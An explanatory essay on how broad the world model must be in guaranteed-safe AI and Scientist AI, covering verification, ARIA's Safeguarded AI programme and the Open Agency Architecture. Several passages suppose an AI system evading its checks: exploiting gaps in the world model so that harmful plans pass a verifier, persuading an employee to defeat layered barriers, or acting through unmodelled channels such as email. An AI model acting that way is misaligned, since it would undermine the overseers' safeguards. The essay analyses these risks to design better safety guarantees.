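# How Broad a World Model Must Be in Guaranteed-Safe AI and Scientist AI

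## Guaranteed-safe AI, Scientist AI and the meaning of breadth

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which a proof, or a calculated bound on a probability, shows that an AI system will stay within stated limits on harm. Scientist AI is a proposed system that generates theories to explain data and answers questions with probabilities, and one of its intended uses is to check what other AI systems are about to do. Both depend on a world model, a mathematical description of what would happen in the world as a result of an AI system's output. If the model omits an effect, neither the proof nor the probability covers it. Researchers disagree about how much physics, biology and human behaviour the model must contain, and some doubt that anyone can build one that contains enough.

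### The parts of guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing gives only limited evidence of safety. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers, for example, may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. As an alternative, the paper proposes safety arguments with openly stated assumptions about the world, so that regulators and outsiders can challenge those assumptions.

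That argument has three components, illustrated by one of the paper's examples, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. For the screening system, it requires the risk of harmful applications to stay below a conservative bound. The world model here describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The verifier is the procedure that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

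The strongest result is a proof that covers every input. If nobody can find such a proof, the verifier may produce an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that converges as computing power grows. The AI system itself may remain an opaque neural network. But people have to trust the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues would like it to be interpretable.

Some guarantees need no world model. If the specification requires only that the DNA machine never accept a sequence on a certain list, the proof needs only the program and the list, because this is a property of inputs and outputs. If the specification instead requires that nobody fall ill because of what the machine makes, the verifier also needs a world model, because illness is not a variable in the program. That model must describe which molecule the sequence produces and what the molecule does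 in the human body. Specifications that mention "harm" may also refer to things that nobody observes directly, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. *AI and World Models* (2026), which proposes an "Engineer AI" on similar lines, makes the general claim that any proof of safety properties depends on the world.

### What the model must include

Definition 3.1 of the paper applies the label "guaranteed safe" to a system that has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a specification and a verifier. Sets of models, or probability distributions over them, may stand in for a single one. The definition adds three criteria:

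1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximates them conservatively.

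Shortly afterwards, Dalrymple and colleagues write that the model "need not be a 'complete' model of the world", because the adequate level of detail and abstraction depends on the specification and on where people use the system. The dispute about breadth is over how to reconcile this sentence with criterion 3.

The two are compatible in principle. Criterion 3 demands only the *relevant* effects, and the specification determines which those are. If the specification concerns collisions between a robot arm and the people near it, the relevant effects are confined to a room. At the other extreme, the paper gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend in complicated ways on many different facts about the world, and the paper acknowledges that a robust formal version of this requirement would need "a very detailed world model". The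 same definition can therefore require a tiny model or an enormous one, and it doesn't specify how ambitious the specification should be. The word "relevant" is also somewhat circular, because someone has to decide which effects matter before the model exists, and that decision already rests on beliefs about how effects spread.

Conservative overapproximation can reduce how much a world model has to predict. A model overapproximates a thing when it allows everything the thing could do, and perhaps more. A model of a pedestrian, for example, might allow any path below a certain speed. A proof that holds for all those paths also holds for the real pedestrian, so the model doesn't have to predict the pedestrian's intentions. It is much harder to see how to overapproximate a person talking with a persuasive machine. A commenter on *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of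 the approach, asked for a sketch of how to produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Criterion 3 requires overapproximation only "if feasible", so a design without it can still satisfy the definition, but that design loses the margin of caution where people may most want it.

### The two parts of Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides Scientist AI into a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories to explain the observations and gives more weight to theories that are shorter and fit the data better. These weights are the posterior, meaning the probability of each theory given the data. The inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct, ideally averaged over all the theories using these weights.

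The board game Go shows why the designers separate the world model from inference. Its rules fill about a page of code, and they are a complete world model because they fix which positions can follow which. Perfect play from those rules is computationally infeasible, and strong play takes a large neural network. Bengio and colleagues expect the same pattern in science, where the equations of physics are short but working out their consequences for a collection of molecules takes an enormous amount of computation. If they are right, a broad model need not be a long one, although inference from it would still require a lot of computation.

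A newer version of the design keeps both roles under other names. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor, which assigns probabilities to natural-language statements, and an Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that would help explain the data. The Predictor can average over the Explainer's proposals or answer directly, in which case it gives a probability without a written theory to support it. The training data distinguish claims from facts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company announces that its product is safe. The data record only that the company made the announcement, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the product is safe.

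Scientist AI has two main uses. As a research aid, it would propose theories, suggest experiments to discriminate between them, and revise the weight it gives each theory after people ran the experiments. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action leads to harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The 2025 paper also lists a third use, helping to build smarter AI systems safely, which is a special case of research.

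These uses differ a good deal in the breadth they require. Most scientific work stays within one domain, and Bengio and colleagues accept that versions of Scientist AI specialised in that domain might be enough for it. A guardrail has no such limit, because its model must cover whatever the guarded system might affect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that Scientist AI could in principle guard any agentic system, however its makers built it.

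The word "non-agentic" can mislead. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge). A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers that concern them, and they design Scientist AI to have no goals and very few affordances, since its only "action" is to return a probability. The 2026 paper calls such a Predictor "disinterested". It is trained on a fixed dataset and never rewarded for what happens after somebody acts on its predictions. Other people could still build an agent around it by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

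None of this restricts what the system can model. A non-agentic system may hold theories about agents, and it must do so if it serves as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues want an honest Predictor to model other parties' planning and deception, and *AI and World Models* assumes that the theories would cover the human social and mental world as well as nature. The designers leave intelligence intact, and it is the element of agency that needs a broad model.

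The question behind criterion 3 also arises in Scientist AI, where a hazard can be missed because the data don't reveal it, whereas in guaranteed-safe AI an engineer can forget to include it. The safety theorems in the 2026 paper measure danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues say these theorems leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information for the posterior to assess the relevant hazards correctly.

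### Breadth, detail, accuracy and horizon

People who debate whether a world model is "complete" tend to conflate several properties. One of these properties is breadth, which is how many kinds of thing a model covers. A model of road traffic that includes cars, pedestrians and weather is broader than one that includes only cars.

Detail is how finely the model describes the things it covers. An engineer can represent water as a continuous fluid or as individual molecules, and the molecular description is much more detailed but covers the same water. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a more abstract description can make a specification easier to express and a proof easier to find, though it may be less accurate. They add that a model need not predict arbitrary properties of the world, or make precise predictions about the properties it includes. A model can therefore be broad without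 describing everything it covers in fine detail.

A model is accurate if its predictions are right. A traffic model could include pedestrians and track each of them to the centimetre, yet still put the chance that one steps off the kerb at a tenth of the true figure. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also produce unsafe decisions. Accuracy tests cover only the quantities the model predicts, so they cannot detect a hazard for which the model has no variable.

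Horizon is how far ahead the world model predicts. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how it affects the safety guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that, according to the model, the system stays safe for n steps. The system should then be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and about 37 per cent after 1,000. The guarantee weakens because it covers more steps, even though the model's breadth and detail stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that operators could deploy a system for a limited period and verify it again before each extension.

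### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues also sort world models into six levels, according to how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the design of the system.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that human scientists have proposed.
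- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full, perhaps with machine learning as a source of drafts.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws, meaning that they allow for everything the detailed physics allows.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

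These levels rank how people build and check a world model, and a model's breadth is independent of its level. A Level 1 simulator could cover the whole world economy, though badly, and a Level 4 model could describe a single valve. Level 5 uses no world model, which is possible only for properties that hold whatever the world is like. Those are mostly input-output properties, which never needed a world model.

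In practice, broader world models tend to reach lower levels. Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know or control the environment, and Dalrymple and colleagues place such work at Level 4 or 5. For systems that deal directly with human users, the economy or sensitive ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that handwritten models can be accurate enough, and they turn to machine learning. They place learning a probability distribution over theories, the approach from which Scientist AI grew, at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the result passes further checks. They also allow one system to mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of its social surroundings. This is sensible, but a guarantee that depends on both can be no more trustworthy than the social models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)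 describes the same range of models, from probabilistic causal models to sound abstractions of physical laws, and says that they "remain challenging to construct".

### From code translation to the climate

The paper's eight worked examples give a better sense of breadth than the levels do. The table lists them roughly from the narrowest world model to the broadest.

| Task | What the specification requires | What the world model contains |
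|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | The new program is equivalent to the old one and free of specified vulnerabilities | Conditions on the program's inputs; what an attacker can and cannot do |
| Rewriting legacy software | The intended function, without bugs | The intended function, inferred from the old code |
| Managing a compute centre | Efficient allocation, legal compliance, security | Tenants, resources and cryptographically secured hardware |
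| Driving | A ranked set of rules for safety and function, with a smaller core for emergencies | The rest of the vehicle, other road users, physical space, weather, human preferences |
| Household help | Diverse chores, with no harm to people | Layouts of homes, kinds of task, constraints on the robot |
| Screening DNA and similar orders | Rejection of sequences that could serve to make pathogens or toxins; acceptance of beneficial ones | The relationship between molecular structure and disease |
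| Medical diagnosis | Correct diagnosis, insight into causes, effective treatment | The human body, and environmental factors in disease |
| Stabilising the climate | A stable climate and a healthy ecosystem | Climate dynamics under various interventions |

The exact order in the middle is debatable, but the general direction is clear. The top three models describe things that people designed and for which documents and source code exist. Driving adds human beings, and the example deals with them partly by applying the full specification only in stated scenarios, which make up the operating domain. Monitors check during the journey that the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they fail. The bottom three models depend on biology or the Earth system, which nobody designed, and a doctor's model of the human body cannot exclude the liver as outside its domain.

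Some of the sketches also fall short of criterion 3. The household robot must ensure that no harm comes to humans, yet its world model covers only homes, tasks and constraints on the robot, and omits how people move about and what injures them. The climate system must protect the ecosystem, but its model covers only the climate. These are brief illustrations, some of them for systems that do not exist yet, so the omissions are not serious faults. They show how easily a specification can require more than its model covers, since adding a phrase such as "no harm" or "healthy ecosystem" commits the modeller to another branch of science.

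### Four positions

Supporters of narrow models hold that a model need only describe one task and its operating domain, because useful guarantees can concern limited targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Others argue for a near-complete model because a capable AI system could cause serious harm through almost any physical, biological or social process, and a guarantee against such harm means little unless the model covers them all. Scientist AI rests on the view that broad learned theories are enough, even if incomplete, provided that the system weighs competing theories and reports how uncertain it is. Sceptics argue, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that nobody can build an adequate model for strong guarantees in the real world, since the sciences lack complete symbolic rules,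 the initial conditions are too hard to establish, and some proposals presuppose "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

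## The case for narrow, task-specific models

The specification determines which effects are relevant, so engineers who choose a modest specification can work with a modest world model. Supporters of narrow models would start by proving properties that are easy to state and depend on few parts of the world, then take on more as their tools improve.

Control engineers already use narrow models to prove safety. Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing safety specifications as routine in automated controller design, and their examples include robots that avoid collisions, medical-device software and drones that stay within a safe region. For the drone, let S be a set of safe positions and velocities, and let the model give the drone's next state as f(x, u, w), where x is its present state, u is the controller's command in that state and w is the push of the wind. The engineer proves that whenever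 x is in S, the next state is also in S for every wind up to a stated strength. By induction, a drone that starts in S never leaves it as long as the wind stays within that limit. The wind is the only part of the outside world in the model, and nobody has to predict it.

A specification for a whole machine can also be simpler than one for its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of recognising a pedestrian correctly in a camera image. A collision between a car and a pedestrian is much easier to define, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety for the whole system when its components are too hard to formalise.

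Partial guarantees are also useful on their own. Dalrymple and colleagues expect "quick partial successes" that would bring benefits even if the most ambitious proposals for guaranteed-safe AI proved infeasible. For example, a verified login program protects a computer even if no one ever formalises "harm".

### Logins, chips and sensors

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) recommends starting with problems that are easier to specify, such as break-ins to computers, theft from blockchains, leaks of private messages and attacks on critical infrastructure, before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". Dalrymple and colleagues take up the idea with more concrete targets, including machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time,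 and sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. A synthesiser that checks orders against a fixed list needs no world model. The other targets require modelling a small part of the world, and how much depends on the wording of the guarantee.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Proving that a system meets this specification depends on the login program, the behaviour of the processor that runs it, and an assumption that nobody can forge a digital signature without the key. The attacker appears in the model only as a source of arbitrary messages, so the engineer can leave out who the attacker is, what they want and how clever they are. The engineer can also leave out how people look after their passwords, but an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid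 credentials, so the break-in doesn't violate the specification. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

A geofenced chip runs only inside a permitted area. It cannot observe its location directly, so the proof needs some physics. In one possible design, the chip exchanges signed messages with a landmark at a known position and keeps running only if each reply arrives within two milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the landmark. The model contains the speed of light, the landmark's position, the chip's clock and an assumption that nobody has copied the landmark's key. It can omit the chip's owner, the program it runs and its users. A chip in a permitted country can still serve users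 anywhere over the internet, so a government worried about users would need a different specification.

A time-limited chip needs an even smaller world model if its limit is a number of operations, because the proof then covers only a circuit that stops after that many operations unless it receives a new signed licence. If the limit is thirty days, the world model must also cover the clock, including how it behaves when someone heats it or tampers with its power supply. In both cases, the proof doesn't cover the chip's workload, and someone could still copy an AI model to a different chip.

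The list also includes a remote kill switch, and changing its design can shrink the world model that the proof needs. If the chip stops when it receives a particular message, the proof has to cover the network that carries the message and anyone who might block it. If the chip instead stops whenever a regular permission fails to arrive, the model can leave out the network, because cutting the connection also stops the chip.

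Tamper-evident sensors need the most physics. Dalrymple and colleagues want a guarantee of "zeroization", meaning that the device detects any tampering and erases its private keys. The model must therefore include the ways somebody could tamper with the device, such as drilling into the casing, freezing the circuits or cutting the power, and the proof must show that the erasure finishes before the intruder can read the keys. The model can omit what the sensor measures and why anybody would interfere with it. But a proof about tampering doesn't cover other errors, such as an intact thermometer reporting the wrong room temperature because it is next to a hot lamp.

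### An AI controller for an electricity grid

These targets are all devices that somebody designed, whereas an electricity grid also depends on the weather and on millions of consumers. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to make formal proofs cheaper and extend them to more kinds of system. The programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), lists energy dispatch among the possible applications. Dispatch means deciding how much electricity each power station should produce. The thesis doesn't list the variables involved, but standard power engineering suggests what a simplified model would contain.

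Suppose an AI controller proposes a dispatch every five minutes and a verifier checks each proposal before it takes effect. The specification requires every power line to carry less than its rated load and every station to stay within its operating limits. It also requires the frequency of the supply, which is normally 50 hertz in Britain, to stay above 49.5 hertz if the largest station fails. The model contains these variables:

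- the output of each station, its minimum and maximum, and how quickly it can change
- demand in each area, as a range around the forecast
- wind and solar output, also as ranges
- the layout of the network, the rating of each line, and which lines and stations are in service
- the energy stored in spinning generators, and the size and speed of the reserve that can replace a lost station

Checking the lines takes most of the calculation. In a common linear approximation, the flow on line l is Σᵢ Hₗᵢ(pᵢ − dᵢ), where pᵢ and dᵢ are generation and demand in area i. Hₗᵢ is the fraction of an extra megawatt from area i that ends up on the line once the reserve stations have rebalanced the system. If demand in each area can differ from its forecast by at most rᵢ, the flow can differ from its forecast by at most Σᵢ |Hₗᵢ|rᵢ. The verifier adds this margin to the forecast flow and compares the total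 with the line's rating.

A line rated at 1,000 megawatts might have a forecast flow of 820. Demand is uncertain by 200 megawatts in one area and by 100 in another. Multiplying these by their corresponding fractions, 0.5 and 0.3, and adding the results gives a margin of 130 megawatts, so the flow cannot exceed 950 and the dispatch passes. The calculation is the same whether demand rises because of a cold evening or a televised football final. The ranges for wind and solar output add to the margin.

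When a station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency begins to fall at a rate of f₀P/2E, where f₀ is 50 hertz, P is the lost power and E is the energy stored in the remaining generators. If the reserve replaces the lost power steadily over T seconds, the total fall is about f₀PT/4E. For example, if the grid loses 1,000 megawatts, the remaining generators store 200,000 megawatt-seconds and the reserve takes six seconds, the frequency falls by 0.375 hertz to about 49.6, which is within the required limit.

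Everything else stays out of the model, and each omission needs an assumption to justify it.

| Left out | Assumption that justifies the omission |
|---|---|
| Consumers' habits and the causes of the weather | Demand, wind and solar output stay within their ranges until the next dispatch |
| Voltage | Separate equipment keeps it close to normal, so the linear approximation is good enough |
| Faults that last milliseconds, such as lightning strikes | Automatic switches isolate them before they spread |
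| Fuel supplies and electricity markets | Each station can deliver the output that it has declared for the next five minutes |
| Hackers | Measurements and commands are genuine |
| Control-room and maintenance staff | The record of lines and stations in service is correct, and staff carry out the dispatch as issued |
| Hospitals, homes and other uses of electricity | Staying within the electrical limits protects them well enough |
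| Emissions and long-term investment | The specification doesn't limit them |
| Any other influence of the AI system | Its only output is one number for each station |

Some of these assumptions are safer than others. If many drivers charge electric cars at once and the forecast error in the first area reaches 400 megawatts, the margin grows to 230 megawatts. The flow could then reach 1,050 megawatts, above the rating, and the proof no longer applies. The range for demand is especially fragile if the controller's choices affect prices, because consumers may respond to those prices. The engineer then has to justify a range that holds for every dispatch the controller might choose. By contrast, a separate proof about the communication links can establish the assumption about hackers, which is one way narrow guarantees can support one another.

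For an AI system, the most important assumption is the one in the last row. A controller that can only send numbers to power stations affects the world through the grid, which power engineers understand well. If it also emails station managers, it can affect the grid through them, but the model has no variable for emails.

The verifier in this example checks each dispatch, so it doesn't matter how the controller chose it. Proving in advance that a neural network will always keep a grid stable is harder, and Ammann warns that finding a direct proof may be intractable. She proposes training a "neural certificate" instead, a mathematical object whose existence implies stability and which is much easier to check than to find.

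### ARIA's change of course

ARIA originally aimed for much more than a verified grid. According to Ammann, it set out in its first thesis, published in early 2024, to show that frontier AI could produce economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which verify its outputs before anyone uses them.

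The applications were domain-specific from the start. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page gives energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as the original examples. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams had joined the applications strand. One of the programme's teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

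In November 2025 ARIA stopped the strand that was to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) is an interview with David Dalrymple, a lead author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper and then the programme's director. He said that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help. He also thought ARIA would probably not have selected any of the teams applying for the main award. ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling, the languages and software that people and AI systems use to write models and check proofs.

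The toolkit had concentrated on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Dalrymple also wanted it to cover software and hardware verification, systems of several AI agents and "more informal knowledge". Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use internet connections in place of dedicated wires, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for those connections.

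ARIA later dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical applications and redirected that work to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. The thesis of May 2026 confirmed the new direction. Ammann, who had by then replaced Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons for the changes. AI had progressed faster than expected, which explains the move from machine learning to tooling. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page also states that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk dual-use AI openly.

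Dalrymple explained the change by saying that feedback is faster in information technology and that the programme needed to have an impact sooner. Neither reason was that broad modelling had failed, and the programme had hardly tested it, since the applications were narrow from the beginning. The change is therefore poor evidence against broad models, although it shows where ARIA expects useful results soonest.

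### Scope, scale and consistency

Ammann's thesis starts with cybersecurity and proposes moving on to hardware, embedded devices and then systems in energy, transport and medicine as the tools mature. She describes progress along two axes, scope and scale. Scope is the range of systems that people can model formally. It grows when they move from discrete to continuous quantities, from certain to probabilistic behaviour, or from software alone to software that depends on physical processes. Scale is how close verified products come to real use, from toy examples to complete components to systems that survive maintenance and attack.

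The scope of a modelling toolkit is different from the breadth of the models built with it. A toolkit that can express both a power grid and an epidemic has more scope than one that can express only computer programs, but the grid and epidemic models may each remain narrow. ARIA can therefore pursue wide scope without anybody building a model of everything. The theory teams on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects are working on languages that could soundly overapproximate many application domains.

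Ammann treats science differently. She says that for climate, epidemic, ecological and economic models, the evidence is mixed and the causal structure uncertain, which may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". She doesn't define the distinction, but an epidemic model could illustrate it. A checker could confirm that the model never has more people recovering than have been infected, that its modules use the same contact rate, and that its predictions agree with hospital records. The model could pass all these checks and still be wrong about how the disease spreads. Ammann therefore aims for more auditable models for science and high-stakes decisions in these fields, and doesn't promise certified autonomy. This is an important limit on the case for narrow models, because a model of one epidemic is already narrow, and that doesn't guarantee that anybody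 understands the epidemic well enough to prove things about it.

Cybersecurity looks more promising because the domain's boundary is easier to define. ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) defines "pure cyber" as attacks conducted "by sending bits through wires". If engineers can specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker who can only send it data has nothing to exploit. The definition excludes attacks that rely on social engineering (tricking people into giving access), misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels, such as secrets that leak through a device's power use. ARIA calls these attacks "real and consequential" and leaves them to other defences. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

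One suggested target in the call is a verified server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. The attacker in the model is remote, has no credentials and can send any bytes. Another example is a system that controls access to a private network. Its proof would assume that the encrypted connection works and that whoever issues digital identities does so correctly. Applicants have to state such assumptions and make their specifications and proofs public.

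ARIA is betting that AI will make these proofs affordable. The call cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, on which off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82, 44 and 27 per cent of the tasks in three programming languages. The models were given the specifications, however, and writing a good one for a real system is a separate problem. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) accepts that doing so at scale "remains genuinely hard".

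ARIA has since announced £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call set a start date of 1 September 2026 and an eight-week cycle in which each team builds and verifies for six weeks before an independent group attacks the result. On that timetable the first attacks would come in mid-October, so there is little evidence yet for judging the projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gives 31 October as the deadline for the next proposals.

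### Narrow guarantees and general AI systems

A narrow guarantee may not cover the risks that worry people most about general AI systems. A verified login doesn't prevent such a system from manipulating voters or giving dangerous medical advice. The grid proof covers a controller that does one job. A general system can cause the same harm in many ways, and it may use one that nobody has verified.

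Supporters of narrow models reply that the guarantee can protect the things an AI system might attack, regardless of what that system is like. Most of the proofs above assume nothing about the attacker's motives or intelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". In the comments on *Provably safe AI*, a discussion of their paper, Omohundro argues that proof checking and cryptographic hardware could make even powerful systems obey rules that people choose.

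The same reasoning explains ARIA's emphasis on societal resilience. If developers release dangerous AI systems without gatekeepers, a society can still make its power grids, water supplies and operating systems harder to attack. Ammann argues that this is better than finding and patching bugs one at a time, because AI helps attackers and defenders about equally in finding bugs, and defenders also need time to install each fix. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once, and a single verified component may protect thousands of systems that use it.

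Narrow guarantees can also be layered, which safety engineers call defence in depth. Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design and release a virus. They would require safety proofs from the AI that designs the virus, the chips that run the AI, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that spread the virus. The attack fails if any one of these barriers stops it, so no single model has to cover the entire plot. But not every barrier is narrow, because the design AI would have to prove that its molecules are safe for humans, which requires a model of the human body.

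The reply works best where an attack has to pass through something that engineers can control. DNA synthesis machines and computer networks are good candidates. There is no comparable device between a persuasive chatbot and the person reading its messages, so resilience to that kind of harm would have to come from something other than a narrow proof.

Layers also help less when the same event can defeat several of them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Two barriers that each fail one time in a hundred would then fail together one time in ten thousand. But if an AI system persuades an employee with valid credentials for both, the failures are no longer independent, and both barriers could fail together as often as one time in a hundred.

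## The case for a near-complete model of the world

The grid controller can only send numbers to power stations, but a general AI system has many more channels. It can write programs, send emails, buy things, hire people and control machines, and it can combine these, for example by paying a laboratory to make something and a courier to deliver it. Supporters of a near-complete model argue from this difference in five steps:

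1. A general system can act through many channels, and nobody can list in advance every way of combining them.
2. A specification such as "no catastrophe" names an outcome and leaves the channel open, so it refers to anything that any channel can reach.
3. If the model has no variable for an effect, a plan that causes the effect can still pass.
4. An AI system that searches for plans that pass is likely to find such omissions, because a plan often looks cheap or harmless when the model leaves out its costs.
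5. The model must therefore cover every physical, biological and social process through which the system could cause serious harm.

The fourth step separates AI from most engineering. A capable planner in effect searches for gaps in its engineers' calculations, which a bridge does not do. An omission that chance events would rarely expose can therefore matter a great deal.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion that the world model must be nearly complete has to restrict the system's channels or accept a narrower specification, and the narrow guarantees do both. The conclusion is about how much of the world the model must cover, and it doesn't settle how detailed the model must be.

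### The Open Agency Architecture

The most detailed plan for building such a model is the Open Agency Architecture. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, published it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a post he described as an early draft. He later became the first director of ARIA's programme. Kolly and Segerie explained the plan at greater length in April 2023 in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread.

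The plan's goal is to end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody could release an AI system that causes a global catastrophe. A top-level AI system, operating under a proof of safety, would plan how to do this and delegate the work to many narrower systems. The task is enormous (davidad mentions an initial phase of building "planetary-scale infrastructure"), so a model of one room or one power grid would be too narrow for it.

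Kolly and Segerie compare the simulation to a combination of Google Earth, the city-crime game GTA-4 and the rocket-flight game Kerbal Space Program. It would describe the world at many scales, from quantum chemistry upwards, with different scientific laws at each. If a robot is doing a chemistry experiment in a room, the simulation must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Otherwise, it can usually leave out the microscopic level. It can leave out more advanced physics altogether, because the checking process would reject any plan that might interfere with experiments at CERN. Kolly and Segerie say it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the simulation must include.

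People and AI systems would build it together, one piece at a time:

- A recommendation system proposes which phenomenon to add next.
- Language models close to human ability draft the formal description, drawing on about two million scientific papers, of which only a handful contain crucial information.
- Other AI services generate sequences of events that the draft allows but that would surprise a scientist, in order to expose mistakes.
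- Human experts review the model line by line, and version-control software records who approved each change and who disagreed.

Davidad expected that this work would mostly consolidate science people already understand. If an AI system learned something humans could not follow, the builders would leave it out of the model.

Scientists often have competing theories, so the result would be a collection of models. The collection would also be "infra-Bayesian", which here means that it can use a set of probability distributions instead of just one. For example, a forecaster who can't justify a 30 per cent chance of rain might still justify a range from 20 to 40 per cent, and a proof would then have to hold across the whole range.

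Once the model exists, the developers train a neural network inside it to choose actions. They then use a model checker, a program that works through a model's possible histories, to try to prove a bound on the probability that the network violates each requirement. The requirements are deliberately coarse, such as Kolly and Segerie's examples of not increasing anyone's probability of dying and not physically hurting people. Davidad compares this to protecting your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, which you can do without knowing anything about music.

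Coarse requirements can still need a broad model. A commenter on davidad's post illustrated the plan with a system that has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and have "no other high-level effect". That last condition concerns everything in the world other than the strawberries and the plate.

### The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis

Davidad's plan rests on several hypotheses. The one about the world model, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that it is feasible to train a model that "specifies enough critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period". A group of humans must also fully understand the model, in the sense that people understand existing science.

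The hypothesis doesn't require a complete model, because "enough critical dynamics" is weaker than "everything". The model needs only the breadth that one task requires, but that task is so large that the model would still have to be very broad. Kolly and Segerie give a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the simulation is precise enough that verifying an AI system's behaviour inside it would ensure proper behaviour in the real world. They also require that the simulation not take too much compute to run, because developers have to train an AI system on it.

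Davidad thought that if any of his hypotheses failed, people would find out before deployment, and the plan would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible for computing time, since people would notice if a simulation ran too slowly. It is much less plausible for breadth, because leaving a process out of the model doesn't produce an error message and may even make the proof easier to find. The AI services that look for surprising events would help with mistakes in what the model covers, but they can generate only events that the model can represent.

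### The 2024 ARIA thesis

In March 2024 davidad added a note to his post saying his programme thesis for ARIA had made the draft "largely outdated". The 2024 thesis has a more modest scope. It calls for an auditable mathematical model of "the task-relevant aspects of the real world" and for a demonstration in at least one narrow domain.

Davidad also gave criteria for choosing the first applications. Scientists should already have a solid informal understanding of the domain and be able to measure it in enough detail. Small differences in the starting conditions shouldn't make predictions unreliable. Ideally, the domain should be difficult only because it has "a lot of moving parts". A power grid meets these criteria better than a parliament does, although the list of possible applications includes epidemics, the climate and research planning.

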